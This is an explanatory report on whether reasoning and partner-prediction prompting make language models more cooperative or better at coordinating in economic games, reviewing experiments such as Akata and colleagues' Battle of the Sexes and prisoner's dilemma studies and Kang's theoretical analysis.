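# Does Reasoning Make Language Models More or Less Cooperative?

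## Which games and which kinds of reasoning are at issue?

Large language models are programs that generate text, and many can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers use short games from economics to measure how these models treat the people and programs they deal with, and their findings on reasoning seem to conflict. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 coordinated better when they had it predict its partner's next move before choosing its own. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that models that reason at length gave less to others than models that answer at once. Whether these findings really conflict depends on what the players stood to gain in each game and on what the researchers counted as reasoning.

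### Games in which giving costs the giver

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, the combination is a Nash equilibrium. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that no player can then do better by changing strategy alone.

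An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Akata and colleagues used these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player 10 points instead of 8 if the partner cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection is therefore the best response either way, but two players who both defect get 5 points each, when they could have had 8 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general condition as T > R > P > S: the temptation to defect alone (10) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (8), which exceeds the punishment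 for mutual defection (5), which exceeds the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator (0). Players can work out that defection is the best response from their own payoffs, without predicting the partner's move, at least when the two meet only once.

Li and Shirado presented the prisoner's dilemma as a choice about whether to give. Each of two players has 100 points and can keep them or give them all to the other, who receives double. Both players end with 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, that player ends with nothing and the other with 300.

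The public-goods game extends the problem to a group. Each member receives an endowment and may put some of it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing in:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (multiplier × total contributions) / group size

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, state that this is a dilemma only if the multiplier is above 1 and below the group size. When the multiplier is above 1, the group gets more from each contribution than the giver put in. When it is below the group size, the giver personally gets back less than they put in, so each player does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do, and nobody gives in the Nash equilibrium.

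In Li and Shirado's version, four players start with 100 points each, and each contributes everything or nothing. The pot is doubled and split equally, so a player who contributes loses a net 50 points and each of the other three gains 50.

| Other players who give | Payoff for giving | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping pays 50 more in every row, yet all four players finish with 200 if everyone gives and with 100 if nobody does. A player who keeps while the other three give collects 250. This is free-riding, which means taking a share of a common benefit without contributing to it. The incentive to free-ride depends on the multiplier divided by the group size. Here that is 2/4, so a giver recovers half of any contribution. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used seven players and a multiplier of 1.6, which returns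 only about 23 per cent when all seven share one pot, so rates of giving in the two experiments are not directly comparable.

In the dictator game, only one player decides. The dictator starts with 100 points and the partner with none, so a gift of 30 leaves them with 70 and 30. A player who cares only about their own points gives nothing. Unlike in the previous two games, nobody doubles the gift, so giving moves points without creating any. A player who wants the largest total for the pair therefore has a reason to give in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game, where giving requires another motive, such as a preference for equal shares.

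In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of, say, 100 points. If the responder accepts an offer of 30, the proposer keeps 70; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who wants only points accepts any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this offers as little as possible. People are more generous. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites a mean human offer of 40 per cent across 37 studies. Some of that generosity may be prudence, since a low offer risks a refusal. The interpretation of a result also depends on which role the model plays. Li and Shirado made the model the responder, asked for the smallest offer it would accept, and counted a high minimum as costly punishment of unfairness. A low minimum could reflect either a willingness to concede or simple self-interest.

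### Coordination without sacrifice

The Battle of the Sexes, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists under its newer name, Bach or Stravinsky, has a different structure. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. In the version that Akata and colleagues used, the payoffs are:

| | Partner chooses football | Partner chooses ballet |
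|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Each player does best by matching the partner's choice of football or ballet, so there are two equilibria in which the players match, and each player prefers a different one. If both insist on their favourite, both get nothing. If each tosses a coin, they match half the time and average 4.25 points each per round. Two players who take turns getting their favourite earn 85 points each over ten rounds, and Akata and colleagues note that people often settle into this pattern.

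The example shows why cooperation and coordination need separate names. Cooperation means choosing an action that lowers the chooser's own payoff and benefits others or the group. Coordination means choosing actions that fit together, where each player gains from matching the other. A football lover who correctly expects the partner to choose ballet, and goes along, misses the football but earns 7 points instead of 0, so giving way is the selfish choice. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the selfish choice is to defect, whatever the partner is expected to do. Better calculation of one's own payoff could therefore improve coordination and reduce cooperation in the same model, without any change in the model's goals.

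How well a model coordinates is weak evidence of how often it cooperates, and vice versa. Affonso ran 25 models through 38 games and found that coordination rates varied only from 62 to 85 per cent, while cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

An action labelled "cooperate" also isn't always cooperation in the sense just defined. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, paired the prisoner's dilemma with a "harmony game", in which cooperating gives the chooser a higher payoff whatever the partner does. The newer, reasoning models in the study almost always cooperated in the harmony game. This suggests that they understood the payoffs, but it isn't evidence that they would accept a lower payoff to cooperate.

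### One round or many

A one-shot game is played once, so players have no later round in which to reward or retaliate. In a repeated game, the same partners play a single-round game (the stage game) several times and can respond to each other's past moves. People cooperate much more when they keep the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) gives human cooperation rates of 56.1 per cent with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when the partners change.

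In theory, repetition encourages cooperation less when everyone knows which round is the last. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma runs for ten rounds. In round ten, neither player can reward or punish the other later, so both defect, as they would in a one-shot game. Both can foresee in round nine that they will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, implies defection in all ten rounds.

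The backward-induction argument rests on the strong assumption that each player is certain the other is rational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each must remain certain even after watching the other cooperate round after round in a way the theory rules out. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) locates the philosophical dispute in whether players who had been cooperating would still expect defection. People mostly behave as if the end were far away until it is close. Affonso puts human cooperation in the final round of such games at 10 to 20 per cent, and found recent models both above and below that range. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54 per cent through round nine and then dropped to zero.

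The induction cannot start if the players don't know which round is last. If a partner cooperates until the first betrayal and defects forever after, then under the payoffs used by Akata and colleagues, betrayal gains 2 points at once (10 instead of 8) and loses 3 points in every later round (5 instead of 8). If another round follows each time with probability p, the expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p). Cooperation is then at least as profitable as betrayal when 3p/(1 − p) ≥ 2, or p ≥ 0.4. Under these conditions, a purely selfish player who looks ahead will cooperate.

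What researchers tell a model about when the game ends is therefore part of the experiment. Akata and colleagues told models the game would last ten rounds. In most of Li and Shirado's games, the model made only one decision, but the prompt described "future interaction" as uncertain, so a model could reasonably treat that decision as the first of several. Refusing to give is then not quite the textbook best response it would be if the model knew the game ended there.

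### What a model does before it reasons

The claim that reasoning erodes cooperation assumes that models tend to cooperate to some degree without it. This report uses the term "conciliatory default" for a model's tendency, whatever its cause, to give, concede or forgive when it answers without extended reasoning. This default is common but not universal. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 public-goods trials, but DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. The tendencies that make up the default also don't always occur together. In the ten-round games of Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 began by cooperating but never forgave a partner who had defected once.

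*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests that changed the wording of the prisoner's dilemma but kept its structure, and traces much of the models' cooperation to the action labels "Cooperate" and "Defect". Their default cooperation is therefore not good evidence of kindness. Li and Shirado avoided those labels by calling the choices Option A and Option B. However, the generous choice was always Option A in their prompts, and they acknowledge that a preference for one position could affect the answers.

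### What counts as reasoning

The term "reasoning" covers four different procedures. One is chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to write intermediate steps before answering and leaves the model itself unchanged. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o fill in a list with a set number of steps and then state its choice, and they repeated the request until the list had the right number of steps. In one five-step trial, the model clarified the objective, went through the consequences of cooperating and then of defecting, compared them, and finished by allowing for uncertainty and maximising its own interest, a goal the game's instructions had not set.

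Akata and colleagues' social chain-of-thought (SCoT) prompt is also a form of chain-of-thought prompting, but it specifies what the model should reason about. The model first predicts its partner's next move and then chooses its own. A gain from SCoT may come from thinking about the partner, which open-ended step-by-step reasoning may not include.

Reflection prompting starts after the model has answered. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o's first answer back into the conversation and added: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." The request to respond again might imply that the first answer was wrong, and the mention of outcomes directs the model to the payoffs. Also, when the first answer is to give in 96 per cent of trials, almost any change of answer, even a random one, lowers the rate of giving.

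A reasoning-trained model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), to produce long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. In Li and Shirado's games, o1 took about 26 seconds per answer, compared with about 2 for GPT-4o. But o1 and GPT-4o are separate models, so they may differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado assume that models released close together by the same developer share most of their foundations. De Melo and colleagues, who compare older models with newer ones, acknowledge that their models also differ in training data, scale, safety tuning and training on human feedback, any of which could change how much a model gives.

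Thinking mode, a setting that switches extended reasoning on or off in one model or varies its length, removes most of that difficulty. Li and Shirado used it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowing up to 6,144 tokens (word fragments) of thinking, and with Qwen3-30B. This is the cleanest of the comparisons, but it shows only the effect of the extra text. A model with thinking switched off has still been trained to reason, so the test misses any effect of that training on its default behavior. The effect of thinking in one model also doesn't predict its effect in another. Turning it on took Qwen3-30B from 100 cooperative choices in 100 prisoner's dilemmas to none, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 100 to 96.

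The condition "without reasoning" varies between experiments. De Melo and colleagues collected explanations in separate runs, because asking a model to explain itself can change what it does. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model to justify its decision, including the models they class as traditional. Li and Shirado's baseline models could reply with only the chosen option.

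## Does predicting the partner's move first improve coordination?

Most of the evidence that predicting the partner's move first improves coordination comes from a study by Akata and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models play. The design is still useful because it tests separately whether a model can predict its partner's move and whether it acts on that prediction.

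### The ten-round games

Before each round, the model received the rules and a record of what both players had chosen and won so far, and was asked only which option it chose. The rules gave the points for every combination of choices and stated that the game would last ten rounds with the same player. Akata and colleagues replaced the names of the actions with the letters J and F so that words such as "football" or "defect" couldn't sway the answer.

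GPT-4 had to reply with a single letter, so it could not write out any reasoning before it chose. Its only information about its partner was the record in the prompt. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero so that GPT-4 gave its most probable answer.

The study began with 144 games in which two players each choose between two options. Every model played every other model and a copy of itself, for 1,224 ten-round games in all. To score each model, Akata and colleagues divided what it earned by the most it could have earned if both players had acted to its advantage. GPT-4 did best overall, with a score of 0.854. It scored 0.992 in "win-win" games, where one choice is obviously best for both players, and 0.871 in games of the prisoner's dilemma type. It scored 0.798 in "biased" games, where the players gain by matching but prefer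 different matches.

Part of that shortfall may come from the scoring method. In the Battle of the Sexes, the best-known biased game, perfect turn-taking earns each player 85 of a possible 100 points, so it would score only 0.85. The researchers studied this game in detail to find out whether GPT-4 also had real difficulty with biased games.

### A partner who takes turns

As before, when both players choose the same option, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Player 1 prefers football and player 2 prefers ballet. Besides the five models, Akata and colleagues used three scripted partners. One always chose football, one always chose ballet, and one alternated, as people often do, starting with the option the other player prefers.

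GPT-4, as player 1, chose football, its favourite, in all ten rounds against the alternating partner. The two matched only in the odd rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner earned 35. If GPT-4 had switched to ballet in the even rounds, each would have earned 85. Selfishness can't explain GPT-4's choices, since a selfish player who saw the pattern would have switched to earn the extra 35 points.

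The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to explain it either. Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, used other letters, and paid in dollars or coins instead of points. GPT-4 matched its partner in half the rounds under every combination of letters and currency. It also failed to alternate when they presented the game as a cooking competition or a collaborative project. When they gradually shifted the payoffs until player 1 preferred the other option, GPT-4 repeated that option instead.

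### A correct forecast that GPT-4 did not use

Akata and colleagues tested in two ways whether GPT-4 could predict its partner's alternating moves. They first asked GPT-4, while it was playing, to predict the other player's next choice each round. Its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards. They then showed it the record of the same match as a game between two outsiders and asked it to predict player 2's next move. This time its predictions were correct from round 3 onwards.

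GPT-4 could therefore predict the pattern by the middle of the game at the latest. In each of the three even rounds after round 5, switching to ballet would have earned it 7 points instead of none. It never switched, so it was failing to use its predictions when choosing its own moves.

It is less clear why GPT-4 forecast better as an observer than as a player. The difference is only two rounds of one short pattern, which is weak evidence that playing a game makes it harder to predict. The gap between forecasting and choosing is easier to explain. When the model must reply with only the letter of its choice, nothing in the procedure makes it work out the partner's move first. It may just pick the option with the larger number beside it.

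### Making the forecast a separate step

Social chain-of-thought (SCoT) prompting builds the forecast into the procedure. Each round runs as follows:

1. The model receives the rules and the record of past rounds, as before.
2. It predicts which option the other player will choose.
3. With that prediction in front of it, it chooses its own option.
4. The researchers add both players' choices and points to the record, and the next round begins.

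These steps mainly change what the model has written down before it chooses. They don't tell it to take turns, be fair or care about its partner's points, and they give it no new information about its partner. Akata and colleagues also describe the method as asking the model to imagine the possible actions and their outcomes, so some of the improvement may come from thinking about outcomes as well as from the prediction.

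With SCoT, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5 and matched its alternating partner in eight of ten rounds, up from five without SCoT. This is consistent with GPT-4 choosing football in the first four rounds and alternating from the fifth. It would then have missed its partner only in rounds 2 and 4 and chosen football in seven rounds, the share Akata and colleagues report. With these choices, GPT-4 would have earned 71 points instead of 50, and its partner 65 instead of 35.

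Round 5 is also when GPT-4's forecasts became correct in the earlier test, when it was a player. SCoT apparently led GPT-4 to use what it had worked out about its partner, but didn't help it work this out any sooner. The two early misses happened because GPT-4 was still learning the pattern.

Akata and colleagues ran the same comparison with GPT-4's other partners and with GPT-4 in each of the two player positions. The table gives the number of rounds out of ten in which GPT-4 and its partner matched.

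| Partner | GPT-4 as player 1 | With SCoT | GPT-4 as player 2 | With SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always football | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always ballet | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Alternating | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-4 without SCoT | 6 | 9 | 6 | 10 |

SCoT raised the average number of matches across these eight partners from 7 to 9 when GPT-4 was player 1, and from under 4 to almost 9 when it was player 2. The largest gains came with partners who kept choosing football while GPT-4, as player 2, preferred ballet. Without SCoT, GPT-4 chose ballet every time with the partner who always chose football, and both players scored no points. With SCoT, it chose football in all ten rounds and earned 70 points.

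Giving way to a stubborn partner raises both players' scores, but the partner gains more. When GPT-4 was player 1 and its partner always chose ballet, SCoT raised GPT-4's total from 42 points to 63 and its partner's from 60 to 90. A player who reliably predicts and adapts benefits a partner who never gives way even more than one who takes turns.

In one pairing, with GPT-4 as player 2 and a partner that alternated, SCoT instead reduced the matches from five to three. The study's main illustration of SCoT, the improvement from 50 to 80 per cent with the alternating partner, therefore depends on which player GPT-4 was. Both changes also rest on few observations. Every rate that Akata and colleagues report for these pairings is a multiple of ten per cent, as a single ten-round game per pairing would produce, so the gain amounts to three rounds and the loss to two. The general improvement across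 partners is better supported than either figure. That improvement also suggests that SCoT works most dependably when the partner's behaviour is simple. One round is enough to guess the next move of a partner who never changes, but alternation takes several rounds to recognise.

### The experiment with people

A scripted partner can't respond to being treated better, so Akata and colleagues also had 195 people, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, play against GPT-4. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4 with or without SCoT. Everyone played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma, in varying order, and earned a small bonus for each point. The researchers told participants that they might face a person or a program, and asked them after each game which they thought they had played.

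Akata and colleagues report a Bayes factor for each result, which measures how many times more likely the data are if SCoT has an effect than if it has none. In the Battle of the Sexes, participants who faced GPT-4 with SCoT earned higher scores (Bayes factor 80.6) and matched their partner more often (Bayes factor 13.4). This is stronger evidence than the games with scripted partners because participants were randomly assigned, and it comes from play with people, the partners that matter most in practice. The result doesn't show how much of the extra matching came from GPT-4's own choices and how much from people who noticed a responsive partner and became more flexible.

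In the prisoner's dilemma, SCoT made no detectable difference to participants' scores. The Bayes factor of 0.2 means that the data are about five times more likely if SCoT has no effect than if it has one, which is some evidence that it has none. The two players did cooperate with each other slightly more often (Bayes factor 6.5), and mutual cooperation gives both players more points than mutual defection. Scores could still have stayed the same if some of the new mutual cooperation replaced rounds in which a participant had defected against a cooperating GPT-4. In each of those rounds, the participant would get 8 points instead of 10, which would offset gains made elsewhere. The increase in cooperation may also have been too small to affect the scores.

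Participants were also more likely to think they had played a person when GPT-4 used SCoT (Bayes factor 17.6). The confidence interval printed for this estimate doesn't contain the estimate and is identical to the one for mutual cooperation, so it looks like a copying error. Participants guessed after each game, so their belief may be a result of smoother play rather than its cause.

*AI Meets Game Theory*, Helmholtz Munich's own account of the study, describes the model with SCoT as "more cooperative". As this report uses the terms, the well-supported gain is in coordination. The evidence on cooperation is limited to that slight increase in the prisoner's dilemma, because Akata and colleagues tested SCoT in that game only with people.

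### Knowing the partner's next move in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can use a forecast for something other than coordination. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a scripted partner who defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1, earned nothing, and then defected in every remaining round. It did much the same when the researchers changed the order and names of the options or the currency. In all but two of these variations, the players cooperated together in at most a tenth of the rounds. Both exceptions used coins.

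GPT-4 might have failed to see that its partner had returned to cooperation for good. To rule this out, the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, the first included. The payoffs explain the attraction:

| GPT-4's play against this partner | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates once, then always defects (no information) | 90 | 10 |
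| Defects throughout (told the partner's plan) | 95 | 5 |
| Always cooperates (for comparison) | 72 | 82 |

No strategy can earn more than 95 points against this partner. In the Battle of the Sexes, acting on a correct forecast would have helped both players. In this game, GPT-4 earned five more points by acting on its forecast than it had by retaliating, while the partner earned five points in total.

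GPT-4 didn't always maximise its own score. Against a partner who always cooperated, and with no advance information about that partner's moves, it cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, when constant defection would have earned 100. It also cooperated throughout with a copy of itself. In further tests, it didn't change its behaviour in the last round, when defection can no longer provoke retaliation, or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue. Akata and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may lack the means for backward induction and long-term planning. Eric Schulz, who led the study, told Helmholtz Munich that the AI sometimes seemed "almost too rational for its own good". That describes GPT-4's behaviour once it knew its partner's plan, but a rational and selfish player would have defected against the partner who always cooperated and earned the extra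 20 points. Without advance information, GPT-4 cooperated until its partner defected, but it defected from the start when it knew the partner's plan.

Earlier experiments had found that people forgive a defection more readily if they know that other players sometimes make mistakes. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 this about its partner, it did go back to cooperating after the defection in round 1. It resumed in round 3, according to the 2023 version of the study. If GPT-4 then cooperated until the end, each player finished with 74 points, which is 16 fewer for GPT-4 and 64 more for its partner than if GPT-4 had kept defecting.

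Both messages gave GPT-4 grounds to expect that its partner would cooperate after the first defection. GPT-4 still defected ten times after reading the partner's plan, but it forgave the partner after reading that players can make mistakes, so the expectation alone can't have determined what it did. A player can exploit a partner whose plan it knows, and it can excuse a defection as a mistake. GPT-4 may have picked up the way people write about honest errors. The experiment in which researchers warned people about mistakes also used games without a known last round, where forgiving can raise a player's score. Forgiving didn't raise GPT-4's score, because its scripted partner cooperated from round 2 whatever GPT-4 did.

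These two tests show that a better forecast can reduce cooperation in a model that otherwise begins by cooperating. They concern what GPT-4 knew and don't show what happens when it deliberates at length, since it answered with one letter in both.

### SCoT on models from 2025 and 2026

Tests of SCoT on models newer than GPT-4 have so far given mixed support. The largest, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), used SCoT with Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model in the second half of 2025. Its games were competitive, so the results can show whether prediction raises a player's own score, but not whether it helps two players reach an outcome that suits them both.

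In the inspection game, the model played an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when an inspection is coming and shirking when it isn't. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices over 150 rounds and adapted to them. SCoT raised the average payoff per round for every model Sohail and colleagues tested it on, from 14.2 to 22.4 for Gemini, from 18.0 to 25.1 for DeepSeek and from 18.5 to 27.8 for GPT-4.1. People averaged about 27. With roughly 50 full games in each condition, these gains are based on far more play than GPT-4's three extra matches.

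Without SCoT, the newer models shirked in almost every round, much as GPT-4 had kept choosing football. DeepSeek worked in 1.4 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8 per cent. An employer who adapts can easily take advantage of such consistent shirking. With SCoT, DeepSeek worked in about 40 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 47 per cent.

Better forecasts may not have produced the gains. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's move more accurately than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, yet both earned much more than before. One explanation is that acting on a prediction, even a poor one, made the models vary their choices, which made them harder for an opponent to anticipate and beat. Across the groups that Sohail and colleagues compared, including people, those that switched options more often also earned more. This benefit wouldn't carry over to the Battle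 of the Sexes, where unpredictable choices are harder for a partner to match.

In the other game, rock-paper-scissors, DeepSeek's overall score was about the same with SCoT as without it. The opponents were programs of three levels of sophistication, and DeepSeek's results fell less steeply with SCoT as the opponents became more sophisticated. SCoT therefore improved its results against the hardest opponent but worsened them by roughly the same amount against the easiest.

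Reasoning-trained models may not need the SCoT prompt. Sohail and colleagues tested GPT-5 with its built-in reasoning but without SCoT. It averaged 26.6 in the inspection game, which was not significantly different from people's average. In rock-paper-scissors, it outperformed both people and DeepSeek, and unlike them, it did better as its opponents became more sophisticated. The researchers didn't test GPT-5 with SCoT or with less reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

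In newer tests of the Battle of the Sexes, SCoT has had little left to improve. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, found that two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B with their built-in reasoning suppressed chose the same option in every late round of a game of at least 200 rounds, both with and without SCoT. Their task was easier than GPT-4's, because they were copies of one model and had many more rounds, while GPT-4 had only ten rounds with a partner who switched options every round. Neither Kang nor Sohail and colleagues tested a newer model with a partner who takes turns, so their results don't show whether such a model would still need SCoT to take turns too.

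## Why does prediction help in some games and not in others?

Predicting a partner's move improves a player's own choice only if the best choice depends on what the partner does. It does in the Battle of the Sexes, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, defecting now can change how the partner plays later, and predicting only the next move misses that effect. Kang worked out the consequences for agents that predict one move and for agents that plan against a partner's whole strategy, then tested both on Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model from 2026.

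### What a correct forecast is worth

The table uses the payoffs from Akata and colleagues. For the Battle of the Sexes, it shows the payoffs of the player who prefers football.

| Forecast | Payoff of each reply | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Partner chooses football | Football 10, ballet 0 | Football |
| Partner chooses ballet | Football 0, ballet 7 | Ballet |
| Partner cooperates | Cooperate 8, defect 10 | Defect |
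| Partner defects | Cooperate 0, defect 5 | Defect |

Suppose the partner is equally likely to make either move. In the Battle of the Sexes, the football lover without a forecast does best by always choosing football, which earns an average of 5 points a round. With a correct forecast every round, the same player always matches the partner and averages 8.5, a gain of 3.5 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player does best by always defecting and averages 7.5 with or without a forecast.

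A forecast can be useful without being certain. If the football lover expects the partner to choose ballet with probability b, choosing ballet earns 7b points on average and choosing football earns 10(1 − b), so ballet is better once b exceeds 10/17, or about 59 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the player expects the partner to cooperate with probability c, defecting earns 5 − 3c more points on average than cooperating. That advantage shrinks from 5 points to 2 as c rises from 0 to 1, so defecting earns more whatever the forecast.

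A forecast can still matter to a player who cares somewhat about the partner's points. If the partner cooperates, a player who cooperates instead of defecting loses 2 points and gives the partner 8 more. If the partner defects, the player loses 5 and gives the partner 5 more. A player who values the partner's points half as much as their own would therefore cooperate with an expected cooperator but not with an expected defector. This may be why SCoT slightly increased mutual cooperation when GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma with people.

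### When later rounds make cooperation pay

With a partner who answers one defection by defecting forever, cooperation pays if the chance of another round is at least 0.4. The threshold is the same for a player who simply cares less about later points. If δ is the weight on the next round's points relative to this round's, for either reason, cooperating throughout is worth 8 / (1 − δ) and defecting from now on is worth 10 + 5δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when:

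δ ≥ (10 − 8) / (10 − 5) = 0.4

This is a low bar. If the weight comes only from the chance of another round, a game that lasts 1.7 rounds on average is long enough. But the bar rises if the partner forgives sooner, as the same calculation shows for other partners:

| Partner's response to a defection | Weight on the next round at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| Defects forever | 0.40 |
| Defects for three rounds, then cooperates again | About 0.42 |
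| Defects for one round, then cooperates again | About 0.67 |
| Keeps cooperating | None is high enough |

All four partners cooperate until the player defects, so the correct forecast for the next round is the same for each, but the best plan depends on the partner. To choose well, the player has to predict how the partner would respond to a defection, even if the player never defects. GPT-4 had this information when it learned in advance that its partner would defect once and then cooperate whatever happened, which meant that its own defections would go unpunished.

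A player who doesn't know the partner's strategy must also judge whether cooperation is worth the risk. Suppose the weight is 0.75 and the partner either punishes a defection forever or always defects. Against the first kind of partner, cooperating earns 32 points and defecting earns 25. Against the second, a player who tries cooperation once and then gives up earns 15 points, compared with 20 for defecting throughout. Cooperation is therefore worth trying if the chance of having the first kind of partner is at least 5/12, or about 42 per cent. A player who thinks the chance is lower may defect even where mutual cooperation would be stable.

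All this assumes that nobody knows which round is the last, because backward induction otherwise leads to defection throughout. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the models didn't know when the game would end, and they cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of moves through round 15. Given the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), cooperating with a partner who punishes defection forever could be rational if the models put the chance of another round at 0.5 or more. They could also exchange messages, which may have helped them cooperate.

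Experimenters differ in how much they tell a model about the future. The prompt in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) mentioned only a good chance of another round, while *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of long games, gave a high probability such as 99 per cent. A stated probability lets researchers check whether a model behaves as the threshold implies. GPT-4 did not behave this way, since its choices stayed the same when Akata and colleagues varied the probability. A model that cooperates in a repeated game may therefore have some reason other than this calculation.

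### Where one-step prediction leads

In Kang's analysis, an agent that uses SCoT chooses the action with the highest payoff in the current round, given the partner's most likely next move. Kang proves that if every player follows this rule and learns to predict the others, the players eventually play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round.

In the Battle of the Sexes, both ways of matching are equilibria of the stage game, so players who follow the rule eventually coordinate. They may fail to match at first, because if each expects the other to insist on their own favourite, both give way and get nothing. The theorem doesn't determine which option they settle on or whether they take turns.

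Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma stage game. Players who follow the rule defect from the first round, because defection is the best reply whether they expect their partner to cooperate or defect. Better forecasts can't change this, because the rule doesn't account for how the partner will respond later.

The wording of SCoT prompts encourages this narrow view. Kang tells the model to imagine the outcome of each action and choose the better one for the current round. Riemer and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, likewise give the model its own prediction and ask which option is best "for you in this round". A model that read the question literally would ignore later retaliation even if it could foresee it.

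Riemer and colleagues also score a model's predictions separately from how it responds to them. With their prompt, Mistral Large 2 correctly predicted the moves of partners who always made the same move about 95 per cent of the time in the Battle of the Sexes and 91 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. Such partners are easy to predict, so choosing a good response is the harder part.

SCoT can also go wrong with a partner who really chooses at random. Suppose the partner picks football 55 per cent of the time and the player prefers ballet. The most likely move is football, so SCoT chooses football and earns 3.85 points on average, when ballet would earn 4.5. Kang's proof avoids this problem because all players use SCoT and none randomises.

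### Planning against a whole strategy

Kang's more ambitious rule is posterior-sampling best response (PS-BR). The agent keeps a list of strategies that the partner might be using and updates the probability of each as the game goes on. Each round, the agent:

1. draws one strategy from the list at random, in proportion to its current probability;
2. works out which plan for all the remaining rounds would do best against that strategy;
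3. takes the first action of that plan.

SCoT is a special case in which the agent considers only the partner's next move and its own payoff in that round, and uses its single best guess instead of a random draw. Permanent retaliation is a strategy rather than a single move, so PS-BR can take it into account but SCoT can't.

An ideal player would weigh all the possible strategies together. Kang chose to draw one at random instead because language models produce their answers by random sampling, which makes them poor examples of ideal maximisers. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, drawing one strategy loses at most 1 − Σp², where the p's are the probabilities of the strategies on the list. This limit equals the chance that two separate draws would differ. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of one strategy and gives 10 per cent to another loses at most 0.18. At 99 per cent and 1 per cent, the limit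 is 0.02.

As evidence accumulates, the agents' plans therefore become nearly optimal given their beliefs, and their forecasts of actual play become accurate. Kang proves that play then comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the whole repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing plan. The measure of closeness gives the next few rounds the most weight, because each round counts half as much as the one before.

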